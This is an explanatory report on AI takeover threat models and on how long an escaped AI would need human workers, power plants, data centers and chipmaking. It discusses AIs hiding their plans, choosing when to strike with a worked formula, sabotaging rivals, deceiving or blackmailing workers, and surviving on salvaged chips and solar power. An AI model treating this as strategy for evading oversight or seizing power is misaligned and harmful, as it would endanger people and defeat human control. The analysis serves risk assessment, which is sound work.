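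The AI would have an easier time if people built the industry themselves, for profit or out of fear of a rival country. The factories could then be built openly, and the AI would have to hide only its plans for them. Shulman told Patel that this gives an AI a reason to stay quiet in its developer's data centers. There are a limited number of giant server farms, and people know where they are, but people will keep supplying them as long as they think the AI is on their side. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that people could watch for AIs taking steps toward self-sufficiency. Those steps would be difficult to spot if they looked like a successful company opening another factory.

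Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an AI could wait years or even decades before acting openly, because it has no human lifespan to limit its plans. In the meantime, it could work its way into power grids, finance, health care and supply chains, and let people come to depend on it. By then, they would hardly be able to resist.

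An AI that doesn't age may not mind waiting, but waiting is still risky. People might discover its plans, or a rival AI might overtake it. Shulman adds that some AIs might act early because their developers were about to replace them. Suppose that an AI has a chance *p* of winning if it acts now and a chance *q* if it acts next year, and that there is a chance *h* that something stops it in the meantime. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if

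(1 − *h*) × *q* > *p*

Suppose an AI that spends a year preparing runs a 10% risk of being stopped. If the year would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, waiting gives it a 72% chance overall, so it should wait. If its chance is already 95% and would rise only to 97%, waiting gives it about 87%, so it should act. Spending twenty years to go from 95% to 99% would be worthwhile only if the risk were no more than about 0.2% a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Yampolskiy's longer waits would make sense only if the AI's position kept improving a great deal for decades or the AI was almost perfectly safe from discovery and competition.

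The AI might make itself more secure over time. In *AI 2027*, people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery, and the rival Chinese AI agrees to a bargain. Sable sabotages its competitors. But people might notice sabotage or secret bargains. Turchin thinks that an AI busy building robots in one country would give other AIs time to take over elsewhere. He also warns that seizing a second country might be hard because its political system would be different.

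A long wait before an AI did anything hostile also wouldn't necessarily give people a long time to stop it. If the AI gained unbreakable control after two years and then did nothing hostile for another eighteen, people would have had only the first two years to stop it.

### Whether workers could take back control

Human rulers have always depended on other people's labor, which has limited what they could do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that the threat of a coup or uprising restrains them. It adds that some states gave people education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. States that live off oil money need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. By this reasoning, an AI that still needed people for everything would be in a weak position.

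Yet dictators have stayed in power for decades while depending on people for everything. Any one worker who refuses can expect punishment and will achieve little, so most wait for others to go first. A reader of Karnofsky's essay was more hopeful about resistance to an AI, because civil wars divide people with competing interests, whereas nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover and would have good reason to unite. But the reader conceded that humanity has a mixed record of coordinating on global problems, and the AI would presumably offer some people a better deal than others.

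Cutting the power takes far fewer people than a general strike. A handful of engineers could black out a data center without anyone else's agreement. That might be enough against an AI confined to a few known sites. If the AI had copies in many countries, engineers in many places would have to act at about the same time and keep the power off. They would also cut off whatever else depended on that power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch an AI off, yet feel unable to because it has no other way to run a hospital or a bank. Tested backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work would make the decision easier. Sable's pandemic is an extreme case of the same problem, because the people who could switch Sable off need it to treat their families.

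If people revolted, force might not be enough to keep them working. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong outlasted a far better armed enemy. Shulman replied that ethical, legal and reputational constraints had kept the occupying armies from easily suppressing those insurgencies, and that an AI could watch everyone through billions of phones and cameras. He also imagines it making people carry devices that would kill them if they rebelled. But until the AI had enough drones or robots to force people to wear the devices, it would depend on police and soldiers, who could refuse too. It also couldn't kill many of the workers it needed. Surveillance would help it catch people organizing a strike, but would be less useful against a technician who did a repair slightly wrong and blamed the part.

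An AI that had only deceived its workers would therefore be in danger as soon as they learned the truth. It would need some other hold over them by then, such as a weapon, a loyal army or a service they couldn't live without. Agent-4 has none of these when researchers at its company find evidence that it is working against them. A whistleblower tells the press, the public is furious, and a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it.

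## The view that dependence on people lasts years or decades

Some researchers and journalists expect an escaped AI to need human workers for a very long time, because robots have so far spread much more slowly than software. If that continues, an AI that escaped soon would have to keep its workers working for years and perhaps decades. People would have that long to find it and cut off its support, unless it had already gained power over them.

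### Why killing everyone could be suicide

Yudkowsky's image of everyone falling over dead at once leaves out what would happen to the AI. The AI Impacts post replies that both sides can lose, so defeating people wouldn't necessarily mean the AI had won. By killing the people who run the power plants and replace worn-out chips, the AI would destroy itself too.

People might notice an AI that practiced this work first. The post's author thinks that persuading or enslaving the people who already have the skills would be much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing, because the specialists who make advanced chips work in many different countries. The author also considers an AI that doesn't mind dying, and answers that it may have no long-term goals, in which case it would also have less reason to seize power and kill everyone.

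That last answer is the weakest. An AI could care about the distant future and still be willing to die, as in Kokotajlo's example of an AI that expects other systems to replace it. An AI that expects its developers to delete it next week also has little to lose by relying on untested skills. But the argument is convincing for an AI that wants to survive and has time to prepare, since such an AI should keep people alive until it can do without them.

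### RAND's four requirements

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organization RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI could kill every human, but not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Vermeer describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

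The team thought that people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. They considered disease a more plausible threat. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet. A combination of germs could probably kill almost everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Third, an AI could heat the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes would be enough to leave people nowhere to live.

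Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The last requirement matters most in the disease scenario, because someone or something has to hunt down the survivors. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND team's full report, found that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

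An AI's dependence on people matters much less in the heating scenario. The gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so once an AI had released enough of them, it could shut down and the planet would still heat up. The Sociable's summary of this scenario lists three minimum capabilities, and surviving without people isn't one of them. Dependence on people offers little protection if an AI can start something irreversible and doesn't care whether it survives.

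Critics object that the study looked at only three methods, when a superintelligence might think of others. They also say that extinction is the wrong test, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control by forcing a surrender could then kill the survivors slowly, even over centuries.

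The second objection is a good reason to treat RAND's result as weak evidence about the point of no return. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. To occupy a country, an AI would need soldiers, robots, or enough people willing to enforce its orders.

Vermeer himself thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps by accident. A few months after the extinction study, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warned that a single software update might put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. If many robots shared a security flaw, the AI could take them all over at once. The damage might be hard to repair, because robots would have replaced the workers who knew how.

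Most of the robots Vermeer and colleagues count are vehicles, drones and other machines that could do great harm but couldn't maintain a power plant. An AI might therefore be able to attack people with robots long before it could survive without people. To reduce the danger, the researchers recommend favoring specialized robots over ones that can do everything, which would also make it harder for an AI to replace human workers. But they warn that restricting what robots can do may have an economic cost.

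### Ten years or fifty

The RAND requirements don't include dates, but Cotra and Lee have both forecast when AIs will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it might happen within five.

Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He gave a less than 10% chance that it would happen within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

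These forecasts give calendar dates, so how long an escaped AI would need people depends on when it escapes. If an AI escaped today, stayed hidden, and didn't affect how people developed AI and robots, it would become self-sufficient within about ten years by Cotra's median, or about fifty by Lee's. The wait could be longer if people discovered the AI and stopped building robots, or shorter if the AI secretly helped them build faster.

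A later escape could leave people much less time to stop the AI. Part of each forecast is the wait for AIs to become intelligent enough to run an industry, and an AI that could defeat humanity might already be that intelligent. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of AIs becoming that intelligent. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AIs were intelligent enough within ten years, but he thinks they would have far too few robots. If such an AI escaped ten years from now, it might need people for another forty years on Lee's view, but for only about two on Cotra's. Their medians differ by a factor of five when counted from today, but the factor could be closer to twenty when counted from the escape of a very capable AI.

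*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) estimates that dependence on people would last even longer, for more than a century, or less if people help. Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that an AI would need, such as self-repair and a sustainable energy supply, and asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of each on a five-point scale. He had defined the highest rating as a problem that might take over a century. The estimate therefore reflects how difficult chatbots in 2024 rated these technologies, and is weak evidence of how long they would take to develop.

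### Why working robots can still spread slowly

Lee's forecast comes largely from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. About six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunch. They seemed useful and reliable, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that they needed more engineering and human upkeep than he had realized, and that delivering lunch isn't very profitable.

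Driverless cars have taken a long time too. Ten years ago, Lee says, Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which meant making a hundred times fewer mistakes. Waymo now has cars that work, but it still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them in more places.

Lee thinks humanoid robots are much further behind. They can dance fairly easily, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it because their hands have nothing like a human hand's sense of touch. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, durable copies after someone builds a prototype that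 can do everything a person can.

Until then, people would have to do the last 1% of many jobs, as at Lee's mine in Chile. This could keep a lot of them at work. If robots do 99% of an industry's work and its output then grows a hundredfold, the industry needs as many people as before.

Cotra's main reply is that poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do. Companies already make humanoid robots, and she thinks these aren't very useful mainly because the AI operating them isn't good enough. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful at once, even if no one designs a better hand.

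She also expects AI to learn the remaining physical tasks at around the same time. Engineers once automated mental work one task at a time, with separate programs for arithmetic and chess. Then language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions all at about the same point, because developers trained them on a wide range of material. Robots with similarly broad training might learn thousands of odd jobs that would never justify a specialized machine. That would be a good answer to Lee's point about the last 1%, which is mostly such jobs.

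Skilled people could help test Cotra's main claim by operating today's robots remotely. If a robot can repair a pump when a person controls it, its body is good enough for that job and the AI is what needs to improve. But the test would have to run for months, because durability matters as much as skill, and better software can't do much about a motor that wears out after a week. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

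Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He said that growth in manufacturing is predictable once it starts, but progress in making robots easy to repair is not. Annual doubling fits his forecast better than hers. If companies make 10,000 good robots in the first year and double production every year, they will have made 100 million by some point in the fourteenth year, which is within Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. This assumes that no robots break. To reach 100 million in ten years, production would have to grow about 2.6 times a year. Ten years of doubling would be enough if AIs could manage with 10 million robots.

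Cotra thinks a superintelligence might do without robots by developing small, self-copying machines based on biology, and that it is hard to show this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find some such method, but thinks it might take decades.

### Whether slow adoption would slow an escaped AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally that change will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from adoption, when people or companies decide to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption spreads through society, and it may require new laws or changes in how companies are organized. Because of these later stages, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the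 economy, even if the AIs themselves improve quickly.

There is some evidence for this view. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites a finding that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He compares AI with electricity, which factories could use fully only after reorganizing their work.

Another part of the argument, as Cotra summarizes it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), is that products such as driverless cars have to learn from real-world failures, which means waiting for them to happen and finding people willing to take the risk.

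Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that an AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. But they treat protecting people from a hostile AI as a separate question from slow diffusion, and think people can keep AI under control without much difficulty, even if its goals are wrong. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AIs learn to improve themselves. Their argument therefore leaves open whether slow diffusion would hold back an AI that had already escaped, and the answer depends on the limit.

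An escaped AI wouldn't need to win over customers or wait for managers to change their habits, at least in factories it ran itself. It also wouldn't need its robots to make a profit, as long as it had money or materials from somewhere else. Suppose that a robot works for *h* hours before it breaks down, and that repairing it, including making the parts, takes *r* hours of robot labor. The share of the robots' time left for other work is

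1 − *r*/*h*

If robots break down after every 100 hours of work and each repair takes 50 hours of another robot's time, they have half their time left for other work. Few companies would buy such robots while people could do the work more cheaply, but an AI without human workers could get by with twice as many robots. If each repair took 110 hours, the robots would break down faster than they could fix one another, and adding more wouldn't help. An AI could therefore start using robots well before they made commercial sense, but only if they could keep up with their own repairs.

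In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that regulation would constrain even a hidden AI with a trillion dollars and the thinking power of a million workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. People hired to build killer robots would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. If the AI built on a remote island instead, it might first have to spend years building ports and airports. It could make small arms in scattered secret workshops, but not the heavy equipment it would need to win a global war.

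Readers replied that an AI could hire or blackmail people to act for it. One pointed out that workers in an Amazon warehouse already follow instructions from computers about what to pack and where to send it. Lee said he had trouble seeing how an AI would get from there to taking over the world. He is probably right that an AI couldn't secretly build an army from nothing. But officials and workers would have much less reason to suspect a factory that made ordinary household robots, and an AI that controlled a government could issue its own permits.

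Lee also argues in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025) that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. He notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power, because their ideas were useful only to governments that could mobilize vast resources. The comparison would be stronger if either man had tried to seize power. Lee also argues that an escaped AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best AI. This argument is more persuasive, though like Buterin's it assumes that people have AIs they can trust.

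Slow diffusion before an escape would also leave fewer robots for the AI to take over, but this benefit could disappear first in the industry that matters most to the AI. Cotra expects AI companies to automate quickly because they like new technology and face relatively little regulation. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could try to do the supplier's work itself.

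## How long power plants, data centers and chips would run without people

The argument that an AI would destroy itself by killing the people who maintain it depends on how soon the machines would stop. A data center's batteries last minutes, but many of its chips could work for a decade or more. The limit that matters depends on what has happened to the people.

If people keep working because they don't know about the escape, technicians replace failed chips and trucks bring fuel, so failure rates and delivery times affect only how fast the AI can expand. If people know and cut off the AI's supplies, the grid still serves everyone else, but the AI can run only as long as its chips and the fuel and parts at its own sites last. If people are gone, the grid fails as well, and all the limits below apply.

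### The first three days at a data center

A data center that loses grid power switches to batteries, which typically last 2 to 10 minutes according to ABB, an electrical equipment maker. They only need to last until the backup generators start, which takes up to 10 seconds according to Mission Critical's *What's hiding in high-density deployments*. But the batteries usually power the servers and not the cooling machinery, so the chips keep producing heat with little to carry it away. Some sites keep a tank of chilled water. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* explains that the tank slows the rise in temperature while the chillers restart. The tank can't replace the chillers, so if the generators didn't start, the chips might overheat before the batteries ran out.

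Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) notes that most data center operators use diesel generators for backup power. A site typically stores enough fuel for 24 to 72 hours, according to ABB. Uptime Institute's standard for data centers requires at least 12 hours, Mission Critical reported. An AI could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of its chips. A site that ran only one of its ten generators could make three days of fuel last about a month, but it would lose nine tenths of its computing power.

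A typical site could therefore run at full power for at most about three days after people cut it off. They could shorten that by walking in and stopping the generators.

### Power plants without operators

The generators on a grid always have to produce as much power as customers are using. When customers use more than that, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) recounts how the frequency in Texas dropped from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.4 during a winter storm in February 2021, before operators could disconnect enough customers. If the frequency falls too far, power plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which leaves even less power on the grid.

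*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, SDStaff Una's answer to a reader's question, gives a useful estimate of how long power plants would run unattended. Una draws on many months in power plant control rooms and on conversations with nuclear operators.

| Type of plant | With nobody in the control room | With a crew but no fuel deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many stop within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
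| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days, while the pipelines hold their pressure | Most have little or no gas stored on site |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

Coal plants would not run long without people because they need so much attention. Bulldozers push the coal onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours' supply or a little more. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours.

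The grid would fail before many of these plants did, because each plant that stops makes it harder for the rest to meet demand. In August 2003, a minor series of faults shut down more than 265 North American plants within a few hours, even though operators were trying to keep them running. With no operators, SDStaff Una expects scattered blackouts after 4 to 6 hours and most of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24 hours. National Geographic also expects plants that burn fossil fuels to shut down within a day.

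Both estimates are informed guesses, and SDStaff Una's is fairly old. Gas has since overtaken coal in the United States, so the grid would now depend more on pipeline pressure. Both estimates also assume that nobody is at the controls. An AI that had broken into the control systems could answer many of the alarms itself and disconnect customers faster than people can. It might well keep the grid up through the first day, but it would still need a physical way to move coal into the plants that burn it.

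### Cutting off everyone else

An AI that controlled the grid could make the fuel last much longer by supplying only its own data centers. SDStaff Una writes that human operators might do something similar if they had warning, by cutting off whole districts, ignoring minor alarms, and splitting the grid into islands so that one failing plant couldn't bring down the others. In 2003, operators acted quickly and saved an island of nearly 6,000 megawatts in western New York, which they later used to restart the rest of the grid.

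Powering only a large data center could save almost all the electricity Americans use. They bought 379 million megawatt-hours in September 2026, an average of about 527 gigawatts, according to *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. A data center that used one gigawatt, a size that Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) expects in the near future, would need about 0.2% of that.

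US coal plants that month had enough coal for about 111 to 114 days of normal use, roughly twice SDStaff Una's figure. If a stockpile lasts *D* days at normal output and the plants have to supply only a share *s* of that output, it lasts

*D*/*s* days

At a tenth of normal output, 111 days of coal would last about three years. Coal plants don't run well at a tenth of their capacity, so the AI would do better to run one plant in ten at full power and switch to others as the coal ran out. It then wouldn't have to move coal across the country by train, but the power lines between the plants and the data centers would have to keep working, and plants that had stood idle for a year or two would have to start.

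A dam would be simpler to keep running, since rain refills its reservoir. Geothermal plants and some wind turbines might also last. According to Summiz's summary of Randall Munroe's *What If?*, geothermal plants would run for a few years before corrosion stopped them, and manufacturers typically rate some wind turbines to run for three years. Those figures are secondhand. Many wind turbines also need a working grid to connect to.

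All this helps an AI only if it controls the grid or its operators. Operators who wanted to stop the AI would disconnect the data centers and keep the power on for everyone else.

### Transformers, cooling and networks

Even with plenty of fuel, a data center can lose power if a transformer fails. Transformers raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it at the other end, and replacing one can take years. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which waits averaged 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the wait for high-capacity units was up to four years. One broker told Power Magazine that there was no shortage and that he could deliver a standard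 substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings.

These waits assume that factories are working and thousands of customers are competing for their output. An AI with unsuspecting human suppliers would have to join the same line or outbid the others. If people were gone, it would get no new transformers until it could make them, but it would have many used ones. More than half of the transformers that serve American neighborhoods, about 40 million, are still in use past their expected service life. With most electricity customers gone, nearly all of them would be spare. Large transformers would be harder to swap because manufacturers customize them for each buyer, and moving one takes heavy equipment.

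Cooling is more of a worry. Schneider Electric lists failing pumps, degraded coolant, leaks and faulty sensors as the usual causes of trouble in liquid cooling systems, and a leak can also ruin the hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions during a training job at Meta, only two of which came from the cooling system. But Meta has technicians who maintain its pumps. Without technicians, cooling failures would probably stop many data centers well before the chips wore out. Running fewer chips would help, since they would produce less heat.

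Network equipment should last longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.051% of the switches that connect racks of servers crashed or had critical errors each month. At that rate, only about 6% of the switches would be lost in ten years, even if every such failure were permanent.

### How fast chips fail

The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI systems are widely said to last three years at most in a busy data center. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributed the claim to someone who described himself as an architect at Google's parent company, but couldn't verify who he was. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to a screenshot, apparently from a paid interview, that an anonymous investor posted. Goedecke counters with Google's statement that some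 of its own AI chips were still working at full load after eight years. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that went on sale in 2020.

Failure rates give a better estimate. Suppose an AI starts with *N*₀ working chips, can't replace any, and permanently loses a fraction *f* of those remaining each year. After *t* years it has

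*N*(*t*) = *N*₀(1 − *f*)ᵗ

and half of the chips remain after

ln 2 / −ln(1 − *f*) years

Meta published failure counts from 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 GPUs. Lockwood lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory, for a total of 220. That is 1.3% of the GPUs in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At that rate, half the GPUs would remain after 7.3 years. An AI that started with 100,000 GPUs would have about 62,000 after five years, 39,000 after ten and 15,000 after twenty.

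Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the same training run to calculate one failure per 50,000 hours of GPU use, or about 17% a year. But it counts all 419 unplanned interruptions, including those caused by software bugs and broken network cables, so the figure overstates how often the chips themselves fail.

Even 9% may be too high, because an interruption often leaves the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In another study, of a 256-GPU system, restarting fixed 73%. Many of the other failures need only a reset. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 46% of the maintenance tickets at a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs to software, 41% to hardware and 13% to the building or its environment.

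*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the number of GPU errors can exceed the number of dead chips. Over 855 days, the researchers counted 63,253 errors on the 848 GPUs of one generation in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. More than half were memory errors that the GPU had failed to contain, and a single GPU produced 99% of those. Other common errors, such as a control processor that stopped responding, went away after a reset or reboot. Fewer than 1% of the GPUs had the kind of memory fault that leads operators to replace a GPU. However, the chips were idle about half the time, and some may have needed replacing for other reasons.

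Salpekar and colleagues describe the newest large sample, a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and faults in the GPUs' processors and memory caused 31% of them. With eight GPUs to a server, such faults occurred at a rate of about 3% of GPUs a year. Meta quickly removed malfunctioning GPUs, so the underlying rate could be higher.

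An older supercomputer, Titan, ran for nearly seven years, long enough to show the effect of age. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the rest of the machine and 3,093 through memory errors, together 22%. Hotter GPUs were much less likely to last. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and Goedecke reports that even within the bottom cage, more than 90% of the GPUs in the lowest positions lasted six years, compared with a little over 60% in the highest.

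| Evidence | Yearly loss if every failure were permanent | Half remain after |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, lowest positions (Goedecke) | under 2% | about 40 years |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 3% | about 20 years |
| Titan, highest positions in the bottom cage (Goedecke) | about 8% | about 8 years |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (Lockwood) | about 9% | 7.3 years |

IBM's experience was much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% there, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, half the hardware would fail in one to three years. But a server contains many parts besides its GPUs, and an AI with a capable robot could move working GPUs out of a server with a failed power supply.

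The forty-year figure is not a believable forecast, because it assumes that old chips fail no faster than young ones. Titan also had repairs that an AI without people wouldn't get. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that its operators had to rework the GPU assemblies twice and the circuit boards once. Newer GPUs may be less durable as well. *Leto* cites a finding that the H100 has 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as its predecessor, the A100, possibly because it has more memory. If the cooling works, seven to twenty years seems a reasonable range for the time until half the chips have failed.

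An AI could also start with far more chips than it needs. Epoch AI estimated that four large technology companies had the equivalent of more than two million H100s. An AI that needed only 100,000 could lose 95% of that stock before it ran short, which would take about 32 years if 9% of the remaining chips failed each year. Chips it kept switched off should last longer. Training a new model would be harder, because training usually needs every chip to work at once, and Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. An AI that was only running copies of itself would lose just the copies on the failed machine.

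### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

If chips last for years and the grid for about a day, an AI's survival without people depends on whether it can keep a small supply of power going. A reader who argued with Byrnes about this in the comments on his "Foom & Doom" post thought that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry.

Byrnes describes a scenario in which everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann running on a single chip. The AI has a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes says that solar cells last 30 years and that GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. The AI could find GPUs in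 nearby houses and many more in data centers. Making new chips would take a long time, but Byrnes thinks the AI could wait.

The reader replied that the power grid would collapse within days, so the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes said he had included the solar panel for that reason. He conceded that home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and some rewiring. The reader admitted he had missed that the AI didn't need the grid, and agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, slowly and painfully.

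Byrnes and the reader also began from different assumptions about the AI's equipment. Byrnes treats everything people left behind as spare parts, while the reader assumes that long supply chains have to keep delivering parts. The reader expects an AI that takes over before it has automated the economy to be unable to keep producing robots for at least 300 to 3,000 years, partly because it would have so little computing power.

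Byrnes assumes the robots would be simple, because he expects the AI to supply the skill. Students have built remotely operated, fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, and he thinks engineers could make good mechanical hands from common parts. But making coffee in a tidy kitchen is much easier than rebuilding a motor, and the rest of the plan depends on the robots being able to repair each other. The reader doesn't say how skilled the robots would be, but he expects them to break down regardless.

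Byrnes starts with two robots to keep the example simple, and says there would realistically be many more. The number of robots greatly affects how long they could keep each other working. If, to use invented numbers, each robot breaks down after 100 hours of work on average and the other needs 10 hours to fix it, one of them will break about every 50 hours. Each time, there is roughly a 10% chance that the second will break before it finishes the repair. On average, both will be out of action after about four weeks of continuous work, with nothing left to repair them. Ten such robots, working in different places, would almost never all break down together unless they ran out of the same part. The reader's "weeks or months" is therefore plausible for two unreliable robots, but not for a few dozen that can repair each other.

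Byrnes also assumes that one chip or less is enough to run an AI with human-level abilities, which is open to doubt because today's strongest systems need many. A modern data center GPU uses at least 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, while a 400-watt solar panel might average 80 watts over day and night. Each GPU would therefore need about nine panels, plus batteries. That is manageable for one GPU, or for a typical server with eight, which would need about 70 panels. A hundred thousand GPUs would need nearly 900,000 panels, so a large AI would have to keep a power plant running or use far less computing.

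Electricity would therefore run out first for an AI that depended on the grid. If people cut the power to a known data center, the AI there could run for about three more days. If people were gone and the AI had made no preparations, the grid would probably fail within a day, and diesel generators would keep it running for a few more days. An AI that had already set up its own power supply, with a few dozen robots able to maintain it, could probably keep running on existing chips for ten years or more. If people were still alive, it would also have to stay hidden, which would be difficult if its robots were taking solar panels off roofs.

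## Whether an AI could restart chipmaking without its workforce

An AI that could keep its existing chips running for ten years would have about that long to learn to make new ones. Making chips today takes thousands of specialists at companies in several countries, and much of what they know is practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks restarting the factories without these people could take decades. Cotra expects AIs to know much of the work already and to learn the rest by trying it.

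### From quartz to a working chip

Chips begin as quartz. Refiners extract silicon from the quartz, purify it and melt it, and a machine slowly pulls one large crystal out of the melt. The crucible that holds the melt must be made of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Manufacturers slice the crystal into wafers, thin discs about 30 centimeters across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers.

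A chip factory builds circuits on each wafer in layers. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan, and project a pattern onto it, a process called lithography. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, add new material and clean off the residue. A wafer goes through thousands of such steps.

The finest chip patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it. Inside each machine, a laser vaporizes tiny drops of tin to produce the light, 60,000 times a second in the newest models, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Almost every material absorbs this light, so ASML and the German optics company Zeiss developed mirrors with more than 100 layers to direct it. ASML has 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It can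 raise production only gradually and depends heavily on Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf to do so, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

Most of the best-known chips made with these machines come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and others. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) puts TSMC's share of advanced chip production at 90%. An AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, which come from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base, and TSMC does much of that work too.

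### How long each step takes

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI models at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, gives most of the usual durations.

| Step | Usual time with today's workforce |
|---|---|
| Building a factory | About 18 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States |
| Waiting for an EUV machine after ordering it | 12 to 18 months |
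| Assembling an EUV machine | 4 to 5 months, or 7 to 9 including setup at the factory |
| Taking one wafer through all the steps | Up to several months |
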